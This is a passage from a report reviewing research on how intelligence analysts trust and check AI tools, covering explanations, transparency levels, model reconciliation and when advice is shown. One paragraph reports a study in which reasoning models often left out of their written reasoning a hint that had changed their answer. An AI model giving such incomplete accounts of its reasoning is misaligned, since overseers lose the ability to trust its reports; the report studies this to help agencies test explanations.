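The analysts had to work out who owned a mobile phone. Someone had used it to send the message "I'll buy the gun" to a known criminal with links to an organised crime group. The researchers based the scenario on a real investigation and included too little evidence to confirm any answer, but they expected analysts to choose a man connected to both the phone and the group. Because of the pandemic, each analyst took part by video call and told a researcher what to ask Pan.

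The researchers recorded and transcribed the sessions, classified what the analysts said, and calculated how often each kind of remark or delay occurred per ten minutes.

| What the researchers counted | Analysts with descriptions of Pan's processes | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct remarks about how Pan worked | More | 0.042 |
| Mistaken remarks about how Pan worked | Fewer | 0.005 |
| Gaps of more than three minutes between questions | Fewer | 0.009 |
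| Correct remarks about the case | No clear difference | 0.485 |
| Mistaken remarks about the case | No clear difference | 0.364 |

The analysts with descriptions also reached a hypothesis sooner, although both groups asked a similar number of questions. All ten analysts came up with a plausible hypothesis that the data supported.

The transcripts show how the descriptions helped. One analyst assumed that if Pan hadn't found a path between two people, no path existed. After reading the description, the analyst realised that Pan looked only for the shortest path, up to three steps long, and began asking about other connections. Another analyst knew that Pan treated "associated" as "directly linked", and asked about "connections" to widen the search.

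Every analyst without the descriptions misunderstood Pan at some point. One assumed that the single connection Pan displayed was the only one that existed, and dismissed a woman as a "red herring". Another assumed that Pan had retrieved all the indirect links, and so discounted a key potential suspect. Two analysts with the descriptions also misunderstood Pan at first, but both corrected themselves once they looked at the descriptions.

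These mistakes are a form of overreliance that a trust questionnaire would probably miss. The analysts treated a limited search as a complete one, rather than accepting a false statement from the machine. They could have made this mistake even while quite sceptical about Pan in general.

### How much the Pan experiment can show

With only five analysts in each group, the experiment was likely to detect only very large differences, so it is impressive that it found any. But the lack of a clear difference in how well the groups understood the case means little, because the descriptions might have improved the analysts' understanding enough to matter at work without showing up in the results.

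The researchers made five comparisons. Under a stricter threshold that allowed for this, the findings on mistakes and delays would still be significant, but the finding on correct remarks would not. That finding is also the easiest to explain away, because someone who has just read a description of Pan can repeat part of it aloud. The researchers followed rules when classifying the remarks, but they don't report having the classification repeated by someone who didn't know which group each analyst was in.

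Speed is also an ambiguous benefit. When an investigation can't confirm anyone's guilt, an analyst who concludes quickly may have stopped looking too early. But analysts' comments during the long delays suggest that stopping early wasn't the main difference here. Those without descriptions were often confused about how Pan had found its information, or wanted to pursue questions it couldn't answer.

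The experiment has one advantage over Hood's, which is that both groups could see the evidence behind Pan's answers and only the descriptions of its processes differed. The descriptions were also true, so analysts could learn something from them about the system's real limits. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that information about a search can improve an analyst's mental model, at least for an hour and with a system that has few functions.

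Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong, from the same research group, interviewed six experienced analysts for *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*. They warn that designers of such systems need to understand how analysts gain expertise so that the systems don't hinder it. The Pan experiment was too short to test for this effect.

*A granular computing approach to provide transparency* describes a system that takes over more of the work, recommending lines of inquiry and pursuing them as well as answering questions. Its designers also drew on studies with operational analysts. A description of the system's search limits would still be useful, but the analyst would have to watch for leads it never recommended as well as links it never found.

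### Stories about gaining and losing trust

Experiments can't show much about why analysts adopt or abandon systems at work. To study this in *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*, Dorton and Harper (2022) asked intelligence professionals about real incidents in which they had gained or lost trust in an AI system. They used the critical incident technique, a structured way of collecting accounts of specific past events. The participants included intelligence collectors and analysts.

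The factors that came up most were how well the system performed and how explainable it was. People should trust a machine more when it works, but intelligence analysts often can't tell how well a machine has performed, so they may rely on signs such as a clear explanation or a colleague's opinion.

Dorton later used the same accounts to study how other people affect a user's trust in a system. *ELATE* (2024), a guide from the US research organisation MITRE, quotes two examples from this research. One person trusted a system more because its developers had worked with experts and former targeting officers. In another case, users lost trust because, as one put it, the developers "did not include the [users] enough".

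An analyst who trusts a system because a respected colleague helped build it is using a sensible shortcut. She judges human sources partly by their record and access, and a developer who knows the work is less likely to miss something obvious. But she can't tell from the colleague's involvement whether a particular match between two transliterated names is right.

These accounts also depend on what people remember and what they believe changed their minds. People are probably more likely to recount a dramatic failure than a month of gradually checking less often. Those who never started using AI would have few incidents to describe. Someone may also have gained trust because the machine gave a convincing explanation for a wrong answer and nobody discovered the error. The interviews are good evidence of what matters to professionals, but they can't show whether the trust they described was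 deserved.

CIMSEC's *Trustable AI*, an early account of a related naval intelligence study that used the same interview technique, lists other possible influences, including errors, false alarms and fear of losing one's job. A better explanation of a match score would not ease an analyst's fear that the machine will replace her.

In Britain, Knack, Carter and Babuta of the Alan Turing Institute consulted people involved in national security for *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis* (2022). According to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, they found that machine learning could help analysts sift and prioritise large amounts of data. But they emphasised that much depends on the analyst's expertise, and that designers need to understand the setting she works in. This fits the contrast between Hood's car counters,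 who could check the agent's answer by looking at the image again, and Pan's users, who couldn't see what the system had left out.

The institute's later work concerns the people who read assessments. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examines what must be in place before officials can use AI-enriched findings wisely in national-security decisions. An analyst who knows that a search covered only direct links still has to explain that limit to an official who has never seen the system.

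### Building a machine to fit the tradecraft standards

Designing the machine around rules analysts already follow, such as the tradecraft standards described at the beginning of the report, may be another way to earn their trust. The Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST) is a checklist that applies such standards to AI systems. A system might score well if it describes its sources and expresses its uncertainty clearly.

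Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, tested whether people trust systems more when they score well on the checklist. They built one system for checking identities in security screening and another for summarising text in an investigative reporting task, each with one version designed to score well and one designed to score badly. They recruited 177 subject-matter experts to use and rate the systems. The text task is more relevant here, because checking faces against documents is quite unlike intelligence analysis.

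The versions designed to score well generally did, and people's trust correlated highly with the scores they gave. But Salehi and colleagues caution that a higher score may not mean the person and machine perform better together. They also leave open whether the checklist is related to appropriate trust.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a general liking for a system could raise both a person's rating of how it handles uncertainty and her rating of how much she trusts it. The higher scores for the better-designed versions mainly show that users noticed the features the researchers had added. Neither result shows that the features helped anyone catch a mistake.

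The checklist is still useful, because an analyst who has to describe her sources needs a machine that records them, however well she performs on a test. But an agency shouldn't take a high score as a reason to check the machine's output less.

### When analysts accept a machine's output and when they resist it

The forecasters studied by Logg and colleagues relied too little on good advice, while some of Pan's users relied too much on the machine and accepted the results of a limited search as complete. The difference may come from what the machine gave them. The forecasters had already made a judgement and had to weigh the advice against it. Pan's users depended on the system for the evidence itself and had no independent view of what was in the files.

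If this explanation is right, the same analyst might accept without question that the files contain nothing else about the importer, and an hour later reject the machine's conclusion that the importer is the engineer. She would reject the conclusion because she had thought about that question and disagreed. This would make her look careful, although accepting the search result was the more serious risk. None of these studies compared the two situations directly, so this remains a hypothesis, but an agency could test it by planting known errors in both the conclusions and the searches.

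The findings on explanations also conflict. Explainability was prominent in the incidents that Dorton and Harper collected, but most of Hood's participants chose the format that explained less. One likely reason is that his table of models explained little that they could use. Another is that counting cars or spelling mistakes takes a few minutes, and people can check the answer themselves. An analyst might want a single number for that kind of task, but a full account of the search when she has to defend an accusation.

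The studies agree more closely that ratings are a weak guide to behaviour and performance. Hood's participants said they relied more on the machine, but their behaviour did not change to match. The scorecard study linked its scores to trust but not clearly to better performance. These results show the same problem in professionals that earlier experiments found in lay people.

### Volunteers, practice tasks and fixed machines

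All of this evidence comes from people who agreed to take part, and often only from those who finished. Hood's car counters were unpaid, and more than a third of them dropped out. Analysts who volunteer for research on AI may be more curious about it than their colleagues, or more eager to complain. Either way, they would not represent the analysts at an agency that makes everyone use the same system.

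The tasks also had much lower stakes than real work. Participants counted cars in publicly available images, proofread passages or investigated an invented gun sale. Nobody was trying to deceive them, and their mistakes would not harm an innocent person. Higher stakes might make analysts check more carefully, but secrecy and deadlines could make checking harder, so the direction of any bias in the results is hard to guess.

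Police and intelligence analysts may respond differently too. Hepenstal and colleagues point out that a criminal analyst may have to explain her methods in court, which gives her a strong reason to learn what a search covered. An intelligence analyst defends her work to reviewers and officials, who may ask about her conclusion without ever asking about the search.

The machines were simple compared with the agents now entering analysts' work. In the experiment, the researchers limited Pan to ten processes to avoid overwhelming its users, and they could describe each process's limits in advance. Hepenstal and colleagues had already warned that a system that learns might handle the same question differently on another day. An agent that plans its own searches could handle it differently every time, and a description written in advance might then leave an analyst confident but wrong about what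 the agent had searched.

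## What an explanation should contain

Analysts got little useful information from Hood's table of models, but they could see from the descriptions of Pan's searches where a search had stopped. Explanations can answer different questions, and one that answers the wrong question may not help an analyst judge the machine's output.

### Six questions about one link

An analyst looking at the link between the importer and the engineer could reasonably ask any of these:

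| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| What is the machine doing? | Comparing new customs records with the past year's source reports |
| Why did it link these documents? | The surnames differ by one letter, and both documents name the same freight company |
| What does it predict? | Another shipment to the same firm within a month |
| How sure should she be? | About 60 in 100 links with this score have turned out to be right |
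| Where does it fail? | It often joins different people with transliterated names |
| What would change its answer? | Different dates of birth would remove the link |

Knowing why the machine made a link helps the analyst judge that link. An explanation of where the machine fails also helps her judge later links, because it describes part of the machine's error boundary.

A single score is a poor guide to how sure to be. The National Academies' 2022 report describes a scheme by Endsley and Jones that separates four kinds of uncertainty. In the warehouse case, the data are uncertain because the source report is four months old. The interpretation is uncertain because two different men can have similar surnames. The forecast of another shipment could be wrong even if both names refer to the same man, and alerting the official might achieve nothing even if the shipment arrives.

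The analyst needs to ask "what if" questions to find out what would change the answer. CREST's *AI and System Developers* (2021), a guide from Britain's Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats, gives the example of a rejected loan applicant who asks what would happen if his outgoings fell. But most true answers to such questions are useless. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, illustrate this with a puzzle from philosophy. Some flowers that died because nobody watered them would have lived if the Queen of England had watered them, but people mention only the gardener. Similarly, it doesn't help the analyst to know that the link would disappear if the importer were called Smith, but it does help to know that the link depends on a date of birth, which she can look up. Druce and colleagues say that choosing the relevant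 answers automatically is an unsolved problem.

### Three levels of transparency

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, sorts the information a machine should provide into three levels. It bases them on the idea that people perceive a situation, then understand it, then predict what will happen next.

- Level 1 covers the machine's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes.
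- Level 2 covers the reasoning behind those actions and the constraints the machine took into account.
- Level 3 covers the predicted outcome, the chance of success and the uncertainty in those predictions.

People don't always need all three. Someone in a hurry may be able to decide from just the proposed action and its likely outcome. Chen and colleagues also say that transparency shouldn't necessarily raise trust, because a person who learns that a machine is unreliable should trust it less.

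The model is less useful for explaining where a machine generally fails. Level 3 might include an estimate that this plan has a 30 per cent chance of failing, but to understand the error boundary, an analyst needs to know which kinds of plan fail.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) tested the model on college students who directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a plan and a backup. Each student did eight missions with level 1 information, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three levels. In three of every eight missions, outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report, made the agent's recommendation wrong.

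| Information added | Change in correct use of the agent | Change in correct rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (level 2) | +11% | +12% |
| Predictions and uncertainty (level 3) | +2% | +14% |

Reasons helped the students accept good plans and reject bad ones, while predictions and uncertainty mainly helped them reject bad ones. The students didn't take longer to respond or have a higher workload.

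The agent's errors came from missing information, which probably made them easier to catch. A student who could see what the agent had considered could compare it with the orders and notice what was missing. An analyst could notice a similar gap if a colleague had told her something that wasn't in the files. The experiment doesn't show that she would notice a mistake in how the machine weighed the information it had.

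*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of research using the model, describes a follow-up by Stowers and colleagues that separated uncertainty from other predictions. People again performed best with all the information, but they took longer to respond. The effects on trust are less consistent. DST Group, Australia's defence research organisation, notes that trust rose in Mercado's experiment only when uncertainty information was shown, while in another experiment showing the system's reasoning raised trust and adding uncertainty information didn't raise it further.

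Extra detail can also do harm. The 2018 review describes experiments with RoboLeader, an agent that recommends route changes for a convoy. Participants followed it less complacently when it gave a reason, such as "Dense fog ahead", than when it gave none. But the benefit disappeared when the message also included the time since the information had arrived, as in "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour". The review suggests that people found the time ambiguous. Analysts need to know how old a report is, so clearer wording ("reported an hour ago") is probably better for them than leaving the time out.

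In a second RoboLeader experiment, participants already had information about both routes, and giving them reasons seemed to hurt those prone to complacency more than it helped anyone else. An analyst who has read both documents may likewise gain little from seeing the surnames highlighted.

### Explaining to someone who can disagree

An analyst can understand a machine's reasons and still think them irrelevant. *A Human-Centred Process Model for Explainable AI* (Baber, McCormick and Apperly, 2022) treats an explanation as a way of reaching agreement about which features of a situation matter and why. Its example comes from an exercise for intelligence analysts, in which the evidence mentions boxes of "machine parts", "electricals" and white powder. Two analysts might notice the same boxes but disagree about whether the labels are false. One might then try to persuade the other to ask for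 a forensic report.

The researchers distinguish three reasons why features might be relevant. In the warehouse case, similar surnames and a shared freight company may form a "cluster", meaning that they often occur together in true matches. The analyst may hold a "belief" about why, for example that one man is using a familiar company to move equipment discreetly. A "policy" connects the belief to an action, such as checking the delivery address. Baber and colleagues warn that machines mostly work with correlations, which people can mistake for causes. If an explanation lists the surname and the freight company, the analyst may infer smuggling even though it played no part in the score.

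They turned this framework into five guidelines in CREST's *Understanding the Problem of Explanation When Using AI in Intelligence Analysis*:

- Include the relevant causes.
- Include the relevant features of the situation, given the goals of both sides.
- Fit the explanation to what the recipient knows and wants to find out.
- Involve the recipient in the explanation.
- Where necessary, give information the recipient can act on.

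The guidelines are sensible proposals, but they come from a theory of explanation and still need testing. The guideline on involving the recipient may be the hardest for current tools to meet. Baber and colleagues found that designers had paid little attention to letting people dispute what a machine treats as relevant. The analyst should be able to object that 400 other firms use the same freight company, remove that company from the comparison and see what happens to the score.

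### Model reconciliation

To fit an explanation to what the analyst already knows, a machine needs some representation of her beliefs. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, studied a method that uses two models. M is the machine's own model of the situation, and H is the model it attributes to the person. A plan can be the cheapest available in M but look wasteful in H, and the explanation has to close that gap:

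1. Find the plan p with the lowest cost in M.
2. Check whether p also has the lowest cost in H. If so, the person should already see why it makes sense.
3. If not, list the differences between M and H.
4. Find the smallest set of differences, E, that makes p the cheapest plan once E is added to H.
5. Display E.

Suppose the analyst wants to know before this afternoon's deadline whether the importer and the engineer are the same person. The machine recommends asking a partner agency for the freight company's delivery records. She knows of two quicker ways to check, so the recommendation looks odd to her.

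| Way of checking | Time in the analyst's model (H) | Time in the machine's model (M) |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the director in the company registry | 1 hour | 24 hours, because the registry is offline |
| Ask the human source through his case officer | 2 hours | 12 hours, because the case officer is travelling |
| Ask the partner agency for delivery records | 4 hours | 4 hours |

The models differ on two other facts. The agency has lowered its rating of the human source, and a new customs record about a different firm has arrived.

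If the machine reports only that the registry is offline, she will turn to the case officer. If it reports only that the case officer is travelling, she will use the registry. Once she knows both facts, she can see that the partner agency is the quickest option, so E contains only those two facts.

Listing all four differences would also work, but she would have more to read. Another method lists only differences about the actions in the plan. Here that would produce an empty explanation, because she already has the right figure for the partner agency. The machine could also avoid explaining itself by using the registry, as she expects, but it would then miss the deadline. Or it could compromise by telling her about the registry and recommending the case officer, which takes 12 hours.

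Chakraborti and colleagues measured the same trade-off on maps for a simulated search-and-rescue robot. On average, the robot's best plans had a cost of 5.5 units, and explaining them took 2.5 changes to the person's map. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and took one change to explain, while plans that already looked best to the person had a cost of 16.

The researchers then tested the explanations on small groups of students. In one study, 22 people each explained 12 plans to an imagined teammate with an outdated map. Twelve participants had to show only that each plan was correct and the best available, and they mostly listed every difference between the maps. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and they mostly gave the smallest set of differences that was sufficient. People therefore seem to give minimal explanations only when they have a reason to be brief.

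In the other study, 27 people judged whether a robot's plans were the best available. They earned 50 points for a correct judgement, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for each explanation they requested. Those who asked for explanations judged correctly in the great majority of cases. People also asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the plan was the best one on their own map, presumably because they hadn't worked out every route. So even a machine that has all of an analyst's information can overestimate how much of it she has thought through.

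These studies tested the method under easy conditions. The researchers knew exactly what was on each person's map, whereas a machine would have to guess which databases an analyst had in mind. The robot's map was also always right. If a machine listed the company registry as offline when it was working, the same procedure would make a bad recommendation look sensible. The analyst could at least check, because "the registry is offline" is a specific claim.

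The smallest explanation of a plan may also leave out information an analyst needs for an assessment. The procedure omits the source's lower rating because it doesn't affect which check is quickest, but the analyst would certainly need to know the rating before using the source's report about the warehouse.

### When reasons don't improve decisions

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in earlier studies where explanations had improved people's decisions, the machine was usually far more accurate than the people. People could therefore improve just by agreeing with it more often.

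The researchers therefore chose cases on which people and the machine were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 workers on Mechanical Turk, but many failed the screening questions. The workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. The machine was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the logic questions.

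Everyone who had the machine's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some groups also saw an explanation of that answer, either highlighted words in a review or a short argument about a logic question. Other groups saw explanations for the two leading answers, either every time or with the second shown only when the machine's confidence was low. Everyone judging reviews learned the correct label after each one.

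All the assisted groups did better than the machine alone or people alone, but explanations added no significant benefit. On beer reviews, people were right 82 per cent of the time alone, 89 per cent when they saw the machine's answer and confidence, and 88 per cent when they also saw an explanation of that answer. Replacing the machine's highlights with ones chosen by a researcher made no significant difference either.

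These averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, an explanation of the machine's answer tended to make people more accurate when the machine was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the machine was wrong. Most people could spot those errors unaided, and the researchers think seeing obvious mistakes may have made them more wary.

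When the machine's confidence was low, giving both sides of the argument made people agree with it less. Their overall accuracy didn't improve, perhaps because the machine was still right about 18 of the 25 low-confidence reviews in each set. Someone who simply became more suspicious would have rejected many correct answers.

The confidence figure was a strong alternative to an explanation because the researchers had adjusted it to match the classifier's accuracy more closely. An analyst with an unadjusted match score might gain more from an explanation than these workers did, though she might do better to ask for an adjusted score first.

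### Why convincing reasons come with wrong answers

A machine's reasons are evidence for its answer only if it produces them more often for right answers than for wrong ones. Suppose 80 per cent of a machine's links are right, and it can write a convincing paragraph for nearly all of them, right or wrong. The table shows how much the analyst should learn from reading that paragraph and from opening the document it cites. The percentages are invented.

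| What she finds | Share of right links | Share of wrong links | Chance that the link is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A convincing paragraph | 95% | 90% | 81% |
| The cited document supports the claim | 95% | 40% | 90% |
| The cited document doesn't support it | 5% | 60% | 25% |

The explanation should move an analyst from 80 to 81 per cent sure that a link is right. If it makes her 95 per cent sure, she will accept more right links but also more wrong ones, roughly as people did in the experiments on beer reviews and logic questions.

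An explanation can mislead without containing anything false. In one example from Bansal and colleagues, the machine wrongly classified a book review as positive and highlighted its most positive sentence. Someone who read only that sentence could miss the review's negative ending. Similarly, a paragraph about the importer could describe the surname and the freight company accurately but leave out a conflicting date of birth.

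In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with language models. They first watched people use a model to answer questions, then ran an experiment with 308 lay participants. Explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources, or when its explanation was inconsistent.

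Contradictions in an answer give the reader a reason to doubt it. An agency that asks a tool to polish its drafts may be removing these contradictions, which are one of the few visible signs of a mistake. Sources also help, because an analyst who opens them can check a claim against something the machine didn't write.

### Explaining where the machine fails

The explanations in Bansal's experiments gave reasons for individual answers. Druce and colleagues built CAMEL, a system for a DARPA programme on explainable AI, to help people learn when a machine would fail. They tested it on people with 50 to 100 hours' experience of the strategy game StarCraft II. Each player defended a base with two groups of five marines and could hand one group to an AI agent.

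The researchers had planted faults that made the agent fail in about a third of the attacks. For example, the agent might stop shooting and walk towards the enemy whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. After playing with the agent, participants reviewed recordings in which CAMEL showed what had led to each action and what would have changed it.

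Participants then had better mental models of the agent and performed better. They became better at choosing when to use the agent and found ways to use it despite its faults. Someone who knew about the bottom-left fault could position their marines to draw enemies elsewhere. Similarly, an analyst who knows that a matcher handles transliterated names badly could search for the name in its original script.

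Some players resisted the explanations at first. A few failures convinced some of them that the agent was "terrible". Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no person would fail that way. Players also invented human motives for the agent, such as being "scared of the big enemies". The researchers had to show players contrasting examples of good and bad play, and have them read explanations aloud and think about what they meant.

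That training is one reason not to credit the improvement to the content of the explanations alone. Druce and colleagues also leave the full results to another publication and don't give the number of players in this one, so it is hard to judge how large or reliable the improvement was. As in the earlier Marvin game, the planted faults followed exact rules, which makes an error boundary much easier to explain. The study still gives some reason to think that explaining where a machine fails can help even if giving reasons for each answer doesn't.

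### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes that machines should often give evidence for and against a hypothesis the person chooses, instead of recommending an answer. He calls this evaluative AI. The machine can also suggest new hypotheses or filter out unlikely ones, but the person decides which to explore. This should suit intelligence analysts, who already have to assess alternatives.

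One way to calculate such evidence is the weight of evidence. For a piece of evidence e and a hypothesis h, it is the logarithm of P(e | h) / P(e | not h), which compares how likely the evidence is if h is true with how likely it is if h is false. A positive weight supports the hypothesis, and a negative weight counts against it. Here are some invented figures for the hypothesis that the importer and the engineer are the same man:

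| Evidence | Probability if they are the same man | Probability if they are not | Ratio | Weight (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar surnames | 90% | 30% | 3 | +1.6 |
| Same freight company | 80% | 40% | 2 | +1.0 |
| Home addresses in different cities | 20% | 80% | 0.25 | −2.0 |

If the three pieces of evidence are independent, the ratios multiply to 1.5, so together they slightly favour the hypothesis. A recommendation to treat the men as one person would hide that the strongest single piece of evidence points the other way. The ratios also don't account for how rare real matches are. If only ten pairs in 100,000 belong together, as in the earlier example, a pair picked at random is still very unlikely to belong together, even with a ratio of 1.5.

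*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared a version of this approach, in which people receive evidence for and against hypotheses, with recommendations plus explanations and with explanations alone. People who received the evidence made more accurate decisions and relied less on the machine, but they rejected good advice slightly more often than people who received recommendations.

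*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement in decisions, and participants made limited use of the evidence. They seemed to think about the problem much as people using ordinary AI advice did. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) demonstrates the approach on images of skin cancer, with evidence for and against each diagnosis, but doesn't show whether people make better decisions with it.

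The mixed results are not surprising, because the approach requires more work from the person. An analyst who considers several hypotheses could benefit a lot. One who asks only for evidence on her favourite hypothesis and skims the evidence against it could become more confident in it, even though the machine recommended nothing. Neither experiment tested intelligence analysis, so it is unclear whether analysts' training in weighing alternatives would lead them to use the evidence more fully.

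### Whether the explanation is faithful

Any of these kinds of content can be unfaithful to what produced the output. In Bansal's experiments, the arguments for the logic questions were unfaithful by design, because a researcher wrote them and they had no part in producing the machine's answers. For the reviews, the machine's highlights came from LIME, which uses a simpler model to approximate how the classifier behaves near a particular case, so they can be faithful only as far as the approximation holds.

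Druce and colleagues trained an agent to play the Atari game Amidar and found that a plausible explanation of its behaviour can be misleading. The agent would approach an enemy and turn away at the last moment, which an observer could have explained as avoiding the enemy. But its score collapsed when the researchers removed enemies or moved the player elsewhere on the board. The agent had memorised actions for familiar situations and had no general rule about enemies, so a faithful explanation would have contained no meaningful reason for its behaviour.

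The same kind of test works on language models that write out their reasoning. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Yanda Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025), tested models on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint was also longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so it wasn't just a shortened version of the full account.

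Those models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current ones, but the method is still useful. An agency could run a case twice, once without and once with a note that a senior officer thinks the importer and the engineer are the same man. If the note changes the answer but the written reasoning mentions only the surname and the freight company, the explanation has left out an important influence. That omission would be particularly worrying in intelligence work, where analysis has to be independent of what senior people want to hear.

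Such tests can show that an explanation is unfaithful more easily than they can prove that it is faithful. An agency might remove the freight company from both documents and find that the link remains. The freight company may never have mattered, or the similar surnames may have been enough without it. Testers would have to change several details, separately and together, and they could still miss an influence they hadn't thought of.

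How much an unfaithful explanation matters depends on what the analyst uses it for. If it leads her to a passport record that proves the importer and the engineer are the same man, she can defend the link however the machine reached it. But if she uses it to decide which future links to trust, she may misjudge where the machine makes mistakes. She could spend months checking surnames when most of the bad links come from the freight company.

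## When to explain during a single judgement

Even a faithful explanation can come at a bad time. The machine could give the analyst its reasons at any of these moments:

| Moment | What happens in the warehouse case |
|---|---|
| Before she has looked | She reads the machine's reasons, then opens the documents |
| Together with the evidence | The link, its score and the reasons appear beside the customs record |
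| After her own first answer | She records "probably different men", then sees the link |
| On request | She clicks a button to see the reasons |
| When the machine is unsure | The reasons appear only for links with a middling score |
| When the machine disagrees | The reasons appear only if her first answer differs from the machine's |

Most researchers who have studied timing changed when the machine's advice appeared, with or without an explanation. Their results therefore apply less directly to changing only the timing of the explanation.

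### Advice beside the evidence

The main worry about early advice is anchoring, in which the first information people see pulls their later judgement towards it. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) measured anchoring in 19 veterinary radiologists doing a version of their normal work. They read X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present in each dog. An AI tool gave a confidence figure for every finding and put a red triangle beside those at 60 per cent or above. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses first, then revealed the AI's output and could revise.

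| | AI beside the X-ray | AI after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnoses that matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings that radiologists called present | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on the clearest findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on the clearest findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per image | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |
| Images on which radiologists found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

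The radiologists who saw the AI's output straight away followed it a little more than those who answered first, whether it was right or wrong. The effect is clearest around the 60 per cent threshold. The first group called 20 per cent of findings present when the AI's confidence was just below the threshold and 48 per cent when it was just above. For the second group, the figures were 25 and 40 per cent. The second group hardly changed its answers after seeing the AI's output, so its increase probably reflects differences between the findings. The red triangle seems to have caused the rest of the first group's increase.

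Anchoring occurred mostly with findings that didn't need urgent care. When the AI flagged one of these, radiologists in the first group marked it as present in 76 per cent of diagnoses, and those in the second group did so in 65 per cent. For critical findings, the figures were 67 and 65 per cent. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists put more effort into the critical findings. An analyst might similarly examine a link that could start an investigation but accept a routine one with little scrutiny.

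Overall accuracy was 91 per cent when the AI's output was shown beside the X-ray and 90 per cent when it was shown afterwards, but this comparison is not very informative. Only 7 per cent of the findings were present, so a radiologist who called everything absent would have scored 93 per cent. The groups were also small, and the study used a fairly lenient threshold for significance (p < 0.1). Earlier experiments with lay people, which Fogliato and colleagues cite, found either small gains from answering first or none.

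Early advice may also discourage people from admitting that they don't know. In an experiment from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people withheld judgement 35 per cent of the time without AI advice, but 1 per cent of the time when advice was available, or 7 per cent with money at stake. This effect would be serious in intelligence work, where "we can't tell whether they are the same man" is often the correct assessment.

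None of these experiments showed people the machine's answer before the case, but doing so would presumably anchor them at least as strongly. General information about a machine's limits seems safer to give at that point. For example, an analyst who reads that the matcher handles transliterated names badly knows what to check and can still form her own view of the importer.

### Advice after a first answer

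Answering first protected the radiologists from some of the AI's mistakes, but largely because they ignored the AI. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, and revised about 5 per cent of those that conflicted with the AI's flags.

Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output also did less checking in some cases. All the radiologists could mark a finding for a colleague's second opinion. When they had called a critical finding present and the AI hadn't flagged it, those who had answered first asked for a second opinion 9 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for those who saw the AI's output from the start. These rates varied a lot between individuals, and some radiologists never asked. Still, people who have already committed to an answer may assume the machine is wrong when it disagrees.

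Fogliato and colleagues had expected answering first to take longer, but it didn't. The radiologists still felt slowed down. When asked whether the AI made them faster, their average rating was 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 in the group that saw the AI's output immediately. The researchers think reopening a finished diagnosis is tiring in the same way as returning to an interrupted task.

People in other studies have revised their first answers much more. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts assessed a case, saw an AI's assessment and then assessed the case again. They gave the AI's assessment about half the weight in their final answers, and more under time pressure. The forecasters in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) gave a single piece of advice a weight of 0.55 to 0.65, depending on whether it came from a company's AI, a personal AI or a human expert.

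The form of the answer may explain part of this difference. A person can move an estimate from 40 to 50 without admitting a mistake, but changing "absent" to "present" means reversing the judgement. The radiologists also had 33 findings to reconsider on each image. Experiments can make people pay attention to advice in ways an office can't. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants had to pick out the features the AI had highlighted before giving a final answer.

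Giving a first answer makes the analyst less likely to anchor on the machine's view of the two men and more likely to anchor on her own. That is an improvement only if she judges such cases better than the machine does. Asking her for a probability instead of a verdict might make it easier for her to revise her answer, but these experiments didn't compare the two directly.

### Cognitive forcing

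Asking for a first answer is one kind of *cognitive forcing*, which means intervening during a decision to make people think before they accept an easy answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists, a pause before a diagnosis and a requirement to name an alternative.

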